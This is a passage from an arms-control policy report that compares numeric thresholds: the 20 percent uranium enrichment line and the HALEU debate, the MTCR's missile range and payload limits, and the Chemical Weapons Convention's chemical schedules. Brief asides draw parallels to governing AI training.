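Protection requirements differ sharply between categories. Kemp and colleagues explain that Category I protection has to prevent a theft, while Category II protection only has to detect one early. A 25-kilogram batch enriched to exactly 20 percent contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235 and falls into Category I. A tonne at 19.75 percent contains almost 200 kilograms of uranium-235 but stays in Category II, which made little difference while nobody had that much.

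The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, comes closest to using 20 percent as a ceiling. Under its guidelines, a country that buys an enrichment plant or the technology for one agrees not to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent without the supplier's consent, and a supplier that consents should tell the IAEA. This agreement binds only countries that buy openly. Iran got its first centrifuge designs on the black market, so it needed no supplier's consent.

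### Extending the line to uranium-233

In 1998, Forsberg and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, the lack of a dilution threshold for uranium-233, the bomb material that reactors make from thorium. Everyone in the field accepted that enough uranium-238 would denature it, but the rules classed uranium-233 as weapons material however dilute it was.

The gap arose because the two isotopes were produced and used differently. Enrichment plants produce uranium-235 at every concentration from the natural level upwards, and power companies strongly wanted a line that would exempt their fuel from costly security. Uranium-233 is produced almost pure, and few people had a reason to dilute it. By the 1990s the United States had about two tonnes of uranium-233. It was considering disposing of the surplus as waste, in facilities without the guards that weapons material requires, and doctors were testing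 one of the isotope's decay products against cancer. A dilution limit would have made both the disposal and the medical work cheaper.

Forsberg and colleagues took the 20 percent line for uranium-235 as given and calculated the equivalent concentration of uranium-233. They could do this with ordinary reactor-safety methods, whereas working out from scratch how dilute uranium-233 must be to be useless in a weapon would have required classified knowledge. They first compared critical masses and found that a sphere with 12 percent uranium-233 and one with 20 percent uranium-235 both need about 750 kilograms. They then compared how well spheres of the same mass sustained a chain reaction, which gave about 11.5 percent. They proposed 12 percent, which several countries already used as a working definition and which the international study of 1980 had adopted without giving its technical basis.

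For a mixture of both isotopes they proposed a single test:

$$\frac{m_{233} + 0.6\,m_{235}}{m_{\text{total}}} < 0.12$$

With no uranium-233, the formula reduces to the 20 percent limit for uranium-235. It also rules out combining two materials that would each pass alone. Uranium with 6 percent uranium-233 and 12 percent uranium-235 is below both separate limits, but it scores 0.132 and fails. They then scaled the protection categories in the same way, with an intermediate band for uranium-233 from 6 to 12 percent.

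This is a convenient way to extend a limit to a new material because it avoids reopening the argument over the original limit. It also carries over any mistake in the original. If 20 percent is too high for uranium-235, then 12 percent is too high for uranium-233. If regulators lowered the uranium-235 limit to 10 or 12 percent, the same ratio would put the uranium-233 limit at around 6 or 7 percent.

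### The dispute over HALEU

For decades it hardly mattered in practice whether 20 percent was too generous, until reactor designers started to want HALEU by the tonne. Some new designs are so small that they lose too many neutrons to run on ordinary fuel. HALEU also allows more power and longer fuel life, according to Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. Kemp and colleagues report that most designers favour 19.75 percent. More uranium-235 makes nearly every engineering problem easier, so designers go as high as they can without the fuel becoming HEU.

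Kemp and colleagues, including Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb test device, argue that this fuel is a weapons risk even without further enrichment. Using an unclassified Manhattan Project formula and published data, they estimate that uranium above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to a tonne at 19.75 percent could match the Hiroshima bomb. Many proposed reactors would hold at least that much. They also cite J. Carson Mark, who headed the nuclear weapons design division at Los Alamos for decades and told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent. If they are right, a country with a stock of HALEU would be days from a bomb.

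They want experts from the weapons laboratories to study the question again and independent reviewers to check the result, because the Department of Energy is paying for HALEU and has an interest in the answer. In the meantime, they recommend keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment and requiring anyone who goes higher to protect significant amounts as Category I material. They expect many reactor designs to be able to meet this limit at modest cost.

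The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that September. It noted that research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, which is true but is weak evidence about fuel loads a hundred times larger. It also accused Kemp and colleagues of calling uranium weapons-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass. They hadn't done this, since they wrote that uranium has a finite critical mass from about 6 percent enrichment but put the practical limit for weapons at about 12 percent.

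The American Nuclear Society makes a stronger point when it says that turning reactor fuel into a working explosive is a hard engineering problem, and perhaps an impossible one for certain fuel types. A limit based on enrichment alone ignores the form of the fuel. The society also objected that Kemp and colleagues had asked for a study and announced its result in advance. This objection is fair too, since they wrote that a "key outcome" of the review should be a lower limit. The society also opposed any change by the United States alone, arguing that the present definitions rest on an international consensus.

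Kemp and colleagues responded in the magazine *Nuclear News* in November 2024. Outsiders cannot settle the central disagreement, because precise yield estimates require constants that come from classified tests. Both sides cite the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) in their favour, and both deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American arsenal. In a letter published in January (NNSA 2025), the agency's head, Jill Hruby, noted that all the articles had recommended a risk evaluation and said the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. Hruby left office that month when the administration changed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials heard indications that the study would go ahead, but no findings seem to have appeared by early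 December 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would tighten the protection of Category II material, which includes HALEU in quantity, at fixed sites. The standard for detecting theft would change from early to prompt detection, and operators would have to delay anyone trying to carry off material in bulk and analyse the weak points of their own sites. The Commission admits that the existing requirements date from 1979 and that studies after the attacks of September 2001 found vulnerabilities they did not address. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), condemned most of the proposal but called this part a "bright spot". Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, directs nuclear power safety there.

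The improvement would not extend to fuel inside the protected area of a power reactor. The rules for reactor sites apply there instead, and the same proposal would loosen them, among other things by dropping the minimum of ten armed responders. HALEU would still not reach Category I, and the 20 percent boundary would stay where it is. The Commission proposes instead to change the legal requirements for people who hold HALEU, which it can do on its own authority.

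### Who could move the number

No single body controls the 20 percent line. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could change it for American companies, and Congress could order it to. The IAEA could revise its definitions and protection guidance, but only with its member states' agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus. The protection categories also appear in an annex to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty whose only amendment took from 2005 to 2016 to enter into force. If one of these bodies changed the line alone, the same fuel would count as weapons-usable under one set of rules but not under another. The American Nuclear Society's complaint about unilateral change therefore has some substance, although the United States originally chose the number by itself.

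A lower limit would also be embarrassing, because the United States has worked hard since the late 1970s to persuade research reactors to replace HEU with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. A plain 10 percent limit would put all those reactors' fuel over the threshold again. Kemp and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying Category I only to quantities large enough to matter for security. This in effect restores a quantity condition, nearly seventy years after the United States let the first one lapse.

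The money committed to HALEU also makes a lower limit harder to adopt. The industry's lobbying group asked in 2018 for more than a hundred tons of HALEU a year. Congress responded with a law in 2020 and has since appropriated more than $3 billion for domestic fuel production, including HALEU. Federal law now directs the Department of Energy to support HALEU fuel, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the department's third round of conditional allocations, made in July 2026, will go to a small reactor for the Air Force and a nuclear-powered mission to Mars. Each allocation gives someone else a reason to oppose a lower limit. Kemp and colleagues had called the review urgent because companies needed to know the risks before they settled on their designs.

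## The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram line for missiles

Besides uranium, governments have tried to control the missiles that could deliver a nuclear bomb. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries set up in 1987 to restrict missile exports, defines the missiles it covers by range and payload. The founders were thinking of weapons like the Soviet Scud, but their definition also covers many large drones and the rockets that launch satellites, and members have had trouble with both.

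### Categories I and II

Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, which protect a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, "regardless of their purpose". They may approve a sale only on "rare occasions". The exporting government must first obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated.

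MTCR members will not authorise the export of production facilities for Category I systems "until further notice", and the MTCR describes this as the only activity its guidelines prohibit absolutely. A country that buys a factory, rather than finished missiles, becomes a new supplier. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a history of the regime's first decade, notes that the original guidelines never defined "production facilities" and that the term was still causing problems ten years later. The current list does define it, but the ban's scope is not entirely clear, because it applies only to plants "specially designed" for Category I systems.

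Category II is the rest of the list, mostly parts, materials and equipment that also have civil uses, such as propellants, gyroscopes and vibration test equipment. Exporters need a licence, and each government decides case by case, weighing factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will acquire the item. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before considering the same sale.

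Category II also includes complete missiles that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever their payload. Members added these in 1992 and 1993. Spector (2018) explains in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that inspectors had discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological agents, which can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb. Members also extended the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A missile below both the range and payload thresholds can therefore still get the strictest treatment because of its intended use.

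### Where the two numbers came from

A working group met at the Pentagon on 3 June 1983 to define a "nuclear-capable" missile, according to Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who worked on the negotiations and later wrote a history of them, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his account of the meeting.

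The group based the payload figure on an estimate by a staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. It chose 500, close to the bottom of the estimate. It based the range figure on Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles seemed likely to spread. A planner there would want to launch from well behind the demilitarised zone and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

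Bowen agrees with Speier about the warhead but writes that the distances referred mainly to the Middle East. Speier was involved at the time and describes how the group arrived at the 300-kilometre figure, so his account is probably the better guide to its origin. Bowen may be describing the region that worried the negotiators most.

The group also wanted a third parameter, accuracy. It suggested controlling missiles of which at least half would land within 10 kilometres of the target, because a less accurate missile carrying a 20-kiloton bomb would do significantly less damage to a city. The Category I definition doesn't include accuracy. Its 500-kilogram payload limit is based on a forecast of what other countries' bomb designers could build, and its 300-kilometre range limit on a judgement about the geography of Korea. Members have kept both limits since 1987.

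### Trading payload for range

Range and payload together describe what the founders feared, a missile that could deliver a crude nuclear bomb over a useful distance. A limit on range alone would have caught small research rockets that carry a few instruments a long way, while a limit on payload alone would have caught heavy, short-range battlefield rockets.

However, a rocket doesn't have a single range. With a lighter warhead, the same fuel accelerates it to a higher speed, so it flies further. A simplified calculation, which ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, shows how much this matters:

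$$v = v_e \ln\frac{S+F+P}{S+P}, \qquad R \approx \frac{v^2}{g}$$

Here $v$ is the rocket's speed when the fuel runs out, $v_e$ the speed of its exhaust, $S$ the mass of the empty rocket, $F$ the mass of fuel, $P$ the payload, $R$ the greatest range and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a rocket weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, holds 1,900 kilograms of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. Its maker advertises a payload of 800 kilograms. With that on board it reaches about 1,660 metres per second and flies 280 kilometres, short of the 300-kilometre line. With 500 kilograms on board it reaches about 1,880 metres per second and flies 361 kilometres, so it is a Category I missile even though it falls short of the line with its advertised payload. The buyer would only have to take about 86 kilograms off the warhead to get past 300 kilometres.

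The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has governments "take account of the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'" when they review an export. It defines range as the "maximum distance" that a system "is capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight", measured along the ground. Under the technical notes, range is calculated with full tanks, no wind and, for a rocket, the trajectory that carries it furthest. Limits from how the owner operates the system or from the reach of its radio link do not count. For a drone, the distance is one way, even if the drone is expected to return.

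These conditions make it harder to argue about the number, but a government still needs to know a good deal about a missile's design to calculate it. China's M-11 missile had an advertised range of 280 kilometres. Bowen reports that the United States considered it a Category I missile because it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a smaller warhead that still weighed over 500 kilograms. China's leaders disagreed. Washington had imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan, and lifted them in 1992 partly in return for a written promise to observe the guidelines, but the promise didn't resolve the disagreement over the missile's capability.

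### Missiles that stop at 290 kilometres

India and Russia began developing the BrahMos cruise missile together in 1998. The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* explains that they limited its range to 290 kilometres because Russia belonged to the MTCR and India did not. India joined in June 2016. That October the two governments agreed to extend the range, which sources told the newspaper would need only "slight re-engineering". In March 2017 the missile flew 450 kilometres, according to Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon*, and the manufacturer planned to convert existing missiles too.

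According to Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km*, the engineers changed software and made some propulsion components smaller. If software was a large part of what limited the missile's range, then its range under the regime's definition may always have been more than 290 kilometres, because the definition is based on what the design can do.

The defence publisher Janes gives the original air-launched version of BrahMos a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms, well under the Category I payload. On those figures, a range of 300 kilometres or more would have put the missile only in Category II, where Russia could have approved exports at its own discretion. India's membership did not change the rule on paper, because the MTCR makes no distinction between exports to members and non-members and states that joining entitles nobody to technology. Yet BrahMos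 Aerospace, the manufacturer, credits membership with removing the caps on range. In practice, the 300-kilometre figure had become a limit on what Russia would share with a non-member. The versions for sale abroad still have a maximum range of 290 kilometres, according to CSIS.

South Korea went further and used the numbers to limit its own arsenal. When it joined the regime in 2001, it decided to keep its missiles just below Category I, with an exception for space launches (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). It did so under the influence of the United States, a close ally, as part of a series of arrangements that had capped its missiles at 180 kilometres in 1979. As North Korea's arsenal grew, the two governments raised the range limit to 800 kilometres in 2012 and dropped all the restrictions in 2021.

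### Space launchers

The guidelines say that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", provided that such programmes "could not contribute to delivery systems" for weapons of mass destruction. Hardly any programme that builds its own rockets could meet that condition, because the technology of space launchers and ballistic missiles is, in Bowen's words, "virtually identical". The list names space launchers in Category I. The United States took about 18 months to persuade the other six founders that missile controls would not work unless they also covered space launchers.

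Argentina's Condor II is an example of what worried the Americans. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, and several West European firms, some from countries inside the regime, supplied technology for it. In 1988 American intelligence found that the real aim was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Argentina cancelled the project in 1990, under an embargo and American pressure.

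American intelligence agencies, however, estimated in 1995 that converting a space launcher into an intercontinental missile would be roughly as hard as developing such a missile from scratch. One reason is that a warhead, unlike a satellite, must survive re-entry. But congressional auditors criticised the estimate for presenting assumptions as facts, and the RAND Corporation, in a study commissioned by the Pentagon, concluded that nobody could safeguard a launcher programme against the transfer of its technology to missiles.

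Members also disagreed about what to do with buyers who seemed peaceful. France was willing to sell rocket engine technology to the Indian and Brazilian space programmes until the United States talked it out of both sales. American agencies then disagreed about a similar case. Brazil had sent rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, and the Pentagon considered returning them a clear violation of policy. The State Department thought returning them was consistent with the policy and worried about relations with Brazil's president, who favoured nonproliferation. In the end, the United States returned seven casings to Brazil.

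In 1993 the Clinton administration stopped trying to settle the matter on technical grounds. Countries that wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime could keep their civil rockets if they gave up offensive missiles and ran proper export controls, and as members they could apply for American launcher technology. Bowen compares this to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil joined on these terms in 1995. South Africa joined the same year, but Spector notes that the United States had made its support conditional on South Africa ending launcher programmes that it could have converted to military use. The two countries had similar rockets but got different treatment, according to how far the United States trusted them. A consortium that approved large training runs for civil purposes would also have to judge how far to trust its applicants.

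### Large drones under a missile rule

The regime's founders excluded manned aircraft. An American official explained in 1987 that missiles offer more speed and surprise, and that there was "no feasible way" to control the aircraft trade as effectively because it was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. A fighter that can carry a nuclear bomb a thousand kilometres is therefore exempt. The founders put target and reconnaissance drones, which had no comparable market to protect, in Category I.

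Three decades later, drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper had become ordinary military equipment. The Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft, but it easily exceeds both thresholds. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) gives the official American case for treating such unmanned aerial systems (UAS) differently. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that they meet the definition only technically and pose nothing like the nuclear threat the regime's founders had in mind.

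The United States first tried to amend the rule, proposing in March 2018 to treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II items, except for cruise missiles. This added speed as a third parameter, and the proposal had to include a method for measuring it because the list had none. To win over other members, the United States later lowered the figure to 700 and excluded drones specially designed for stealth. Members discussed the idea at meetings that included five of technical experts and two full plenaries, but never reached the necessary consensus.

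On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own, as national policy, and returned to the threshold of 800 kilometres per hour. Ford explained that the lower figure had been a concession to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and that the national policy didn't need the wider gap because it excluded cruise missiles anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the Commerce Department wrote the policy into its licensing rules in January 2021 and the Biden administration kept it.

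The United States changed its policy twice more in 2025. In January the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners, case by case. The change covered missiles as well as drones, but kept the presumption of denial and the ban on exporting production facilities. On 15 September the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) gives the F-16 as the comparison. The speed test no longer decides whether a drone escapes the presumption of denial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. No further change seems to have followed by early December 2026.

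### Amending the rule or rereading it

Any change to the list needs every member's agreement. Members tightened the rules considerably in 1992 and 1993, when there were about twenty of them, nearly all Western democracies. There are now 35, including Russia, which joined in 1995. Technical updates still get through, and the one marked as new in the March 2024 edition concerns maraging steel, a strong alloy. But Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" for the failure of the drone proposal and complained that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up a sensible reform indefinitely.

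This is a serious argument for acting alone. Fixed numbers go out of date, and under consensus a country that benefits from the outdated rule can block changes to it. Ford also argued that the rule let sellers outside the regime, who attach fewer conditions, take over the drone market. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, although the Emirates deny making any. Turkey, which American officials mention just as often, fits the argument less well. It has been a member since 1997, and its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, found a large market with a payload of only about 150 kilograms, well below the limit.

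Ford argued on legal grounds that the American policy changed nothing in the guidelines. He correctly noted that a presumption, unlike a prohibition, can be overcome, as evidence can overcome the presumption of innocence, and that the guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned. But a court overcomes the presumption of innocence one defendant at a time, while the United States overcame its presumption in advance for a whole class of aircraft, using a speed limit that the other members had declined to adopt. The guidelines also allow Category I exports only on "rare occasions", which is hard to reconcile with an order for more than 100 drones. The list poses a problem for the comparison with fighters too, because it names reconnaissance drones and exempts only manned aircraft.

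There is a stronger case for treating slow drones more leniently than for doing so by reinterpreting the rules. RAND reports of 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomes the 2025 reinterpretation but calls for updated nonproliferation standards and safeguards alongside it. Critics have pointed to the commercial interests involved as well as the possible damage. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports that the 2020 decision followed years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers.

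Vann Van Diepen, who led American policy on the regime for many years, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could set a precedent for conventionally armed missiles, which armies were also using more. In 2025 a CSIS paper used the same reasoning to argue for looser missile rules. It calls that year's change "wholly insufficient" and proposes a presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles. The government has not adopted that proposal.

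Other members could reinterpret the guidelines in the same way for their own customers, since the regime has no court or inspectorate to rule against them. The United States had one vote among 35 in the MTCR, and when it failed to change the text, it changed its export policy anyway. Under Forethought's draft treaty, other members could at least outvote it on questions decided by a two-thirds vote.

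## The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, bans poisons according to what their holder intends to do with them, whereas the uranium and missile lines depend mainly on numbers. A chemical can therefore be a weapon even if it is on none of the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The schedules set out which chemicals members must declare, open to inspection or keep within set quantities.

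### A ban by purpose

Article II of the convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. The general purpose criterion allows toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients that react to form them, only in types and quantities that fit a permitted purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, publishes the full text of the article.

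Article II permits four kinds of purpose. The broadest is peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine. Members may also use toxic chemicals to develop protection against them, for military purposes that don't rely on their toxicity, such as fuel and cleaning, and for law enforcement, including riot control.

Both the type and the quantity of a chemical must suit the permitted purpose. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an official American commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the example of nerve gas, which police may not use to catch escaped prisoners even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose. A research hospital could easily justify having a few milligrams of ricin, but not a tonne.

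According to the commentary, the definition is this broad to cover poisons nobody has invented yet. The commentary also predicted that most governments would still look at the schedules to work out what counts as a weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Russia in particular tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion.

Chlorine shows why the difference matters. It is on no schedule, and a cylinder of it is legal at a waterworks. The world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes a year. The Trench explains that the negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not expect anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again, and that the volumes would have made inspection unworkable anyway. But on 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine burst outside a cave system at Kafr Zeita in Syria, about 300 metres from a hospital.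 An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon (OPCW (2022)). A second team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it (OPCW (2026)). The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

The ban therefore covered chlorine without any change to the lists, but it took more than nine years to establish who had dropped the cylinder. The second team went through more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and entered Syria only after the Assad government had fallen. Even then, it had no authority to make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty. The schedules give inspectors something to check before anyone uses a weapon. A test of purpose can cover any chemical, but proof may come only afterwards. MAGIC raised much the same objection to testing only finished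 AI models.

### How a chemical gets its schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains guidelines for deciding which schedule a new chemical belongs in. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and Schedule 3 the lightest.

| Factor | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | Somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon | Not a factor | Somebody has produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon |
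| Toxicity and other properties | They "would" enable its use as a weapon | They "could" | They "might" |
| Closeness to a listed chemical | Its structure is closely related to that of a toxic chemical in Schedule 1, and its properties are comparable, or likely to be | Not a factor | Not a factor |
| Place in the production chain | Usable in the final single technological stage of making a toxic chemical in Schedule 1 | Usable in a final-stage reaction for a Schedule 1 chemical or a toxic chemical in Schedule 2, or important in producing one | Important in producing a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
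| Legitimate production | Little or no permitted use | No large commercial production | Possible large commercial production |

Past use is the easiest factor to establish, but it can't identify a new poison. Toxicity can, though the guidelines set no lethal dose as the threshold for any schedule. They also include "other properties", because a poison that nobody can store or spread makes a poor weapon. Chemists could reasonably disagree about where a substance belongs, since the difference between "would", "could" and "might" is a matter of judgement, whereas there is little room for disagreement about whether a uranium sample is enriched above 20 percent.

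Members can add a substance that no army has ever tried if its structure is close to that of a listed chemical and chemists expect it to have similar properties. Generic entries extend this idea to whole families of related chemicals.

The schedules cover precursors because someone could otherwise evade a list of finished poisons by keeping only the ingredients. The guidelines treat precursors more strictly the closer they are to the finished agent. The Schedule 1 wording applies even if the last stage of production happens inside a munition, so precursors that mix inside a shell in flight are not exempt.

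The last factor, legitimate production, measures how much trouble strict control would cause and has little to do with how dangerous a chemical is. According to the American commentary, the negotiators also considered possible harm to industry and whether inspectors could feasibly verify the rules, both of which the guidelines omit. The guidelines only require members to take the factors "into account" and give no weights or formula for combining them. A chemical's schedule therefore reflects a compromise between its danger and the burden of controlling it.

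### Phosgene and thiodiglycol

Phosgene is a toxic gas that armies used in the First World War. It therefore meets the test of past use for Schedule 1 and the almost identically worded test for Schedule 3. But manufacturers also use it in very large amounts, mainly to make plastics. This rules out Schedule 1, which is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, and counts heavily against Schedule 2, which is for chemicals that nobody produces in large commercial quantities. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) list phosgene in Schedule 3, with a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes a year.

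Phosgene is in Schedule 3, but that doesn't make it any less dangerous to breathe. If industry had no use for it, it would presumably be in Schedule 1, and a whole country could hold no more than a tonne. Instead, a factory can produce 30 tonnes a year before it has to declare the site.

Thiodiglycol is a precursor of sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, a Schedule 1 agent. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, uses it as its example of a Schedule 2 precursor. Its role in making mustard gas is a reason for strict control. Its civilian uses, for instance in inks and dyes, are a reason to keep it out of Schedule 1, but industry makes far less of it than of phosgene. A site must declare it above one tonne a year. A precursor can thus be controlled more tightly than phosgene, a poison that has killed thousands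 of soldiers, because fewer businesses depend on the precursor.

Any threshold by weight needs a rule for what to add together. The British guidance adds up production at all the plants on one site. Three plants that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare it, because the total is 40 tonnes, while three that expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes need not. Production at separate sites is not combined.

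The convention generally exempts weak mixtures, unless someone could recover enough of the chemical easily enough to pose a risk. As with denatured uranium, the exemption depends on how hard it would be to undo the dilution. Britain counts a mixture if it contains at least 1 percent of a Schedule 2 toxic chemical or at least 30 percent of a Schedule 2 precursor.

### What each schedule requires

The convention's Verification Annex sets out the detailed duties. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Verification Annex Part VI* covers Schedule 1, *Verification Annex Part VII* covers Schedule 2, *Verification Annex Part VIII* covers Schedule 3, and *Verification Annex Part IX* covers organic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

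| Chemicals | Limits on making and holding them | A site must declare them above | Routine inspections start above | Transfers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only; 1 tonne per country; production at one small-scale facility, with exemptions at 10 kilograms and 100 grams a year | Any amount, except in laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year | The same | Only to another member, for the same purposes, with 30 days' notice; the buyer may not pass them on |
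| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating drug | No fixed amount | 1 kilogram a year | 10 kilograms a year | Only between members |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | No fixed amount | 100 kilograms a year | 1 tonne a year | Only between members |
| Schedule 2: precursors | No fixed amount | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | Only between members |
| Schedule 3 | No fixed amount | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | Non-members must certify the end use and promise not to pass them on |
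| Unscheduled organic chemicals | No fixed amount | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | No special rule |

The general purpose criterion applies even where the treaty sets no fixed amount. A government that stockpiled any quantity of phosgene for war would break the treaty.

The purposes allowed for Schedule 1 chemicals are narrower than the four in Article II. They leave out ordinary industry and law enforcement, so neither a manufacturer nor a police force can justify having a nerve agent. For Schedule 2, a site must be declared if it made, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount of a chemical in any of the past three years, or expects to next year. The Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production, so a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up doesn't have to be declared as a Schedule 3 site.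 A company can therefore usually tell from its production records and its plans for next year whether it has to declare a site, without asking what the chemical is for.

The rule for unscheduled organic chemicals covers factories because, according to the American handbook, their equipment might also be suitable for producing chemical agents. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold because those elements are the most common in chemical weapons production. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Chlorine isn't organic because it contains no carbon, so plants can produce it at any scale without appearing in the declarations, even though it is the agent that injured people at Kafr Zeita.

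Most members have little to report. According to the OPCW (2025), 41 members declared facilities or planned activities with scheduled chemicals for 2025. The number of companies under the strictest rules is much smaller still, which helps explain why chemical manufacturers accept the treaty.

### One small facility per country

Even a country that has given up chemical weapons needs small amounts of real agents, for example to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The convention therefore allows each member a single small-scale facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals. Britain's is at Porton Down, in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. This comes close to a working example of a reserved activity, because almost no one outside one named facility in each country may make these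 chemicals.

The rules restrict both output and equipment. A country, whatever its size, may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. No reaction vessel at the facility may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Without this last condition, vessel size would be a poor proxy for output, since a small vessel running continuously could produce a great deal over a year.

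The government must give the OPCW a detailed description of a new facility, with diagrams and an inventory of equipment, at least 180 days before the facility starts work. It must report planned changes with the same notice. Every year it declares what the facility made, how, from which listed precursors and for what purpose, and what the facility will make next year. It must also sign an agreement with the OPCW on inspection procedures. The OPCW inspects on site and monitors with its own instruments, chiefly to check that the declared quantities are correct and stay within the one-tonne limit.

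There are three smaller exemptions:

- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, if the government approves them. Like the extra protective facility, they must make declarations and accept inspections.
- A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals needs neither declaration nor inspection. It may not do protective work.

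The last exemption spares university chemists a lot of paperwork, but it leaves small amounts of extremely dangerous material to national supervision alone. The national limit of one tonne still applies, but it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to reach it. The drafters evidently decided that such small quantities mattered little to a treaty about military arsenals. Drafters more worried about terrorists might have chosen a different threshold.

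Article II defines chemical weapons production facilities to include equipment designed or used since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals. Members must declare and destroy these facilities. The article explicitly exempts the single small-scale facility. Without this exemption, a country could have to destroy the laboratory that tests its gas masks.

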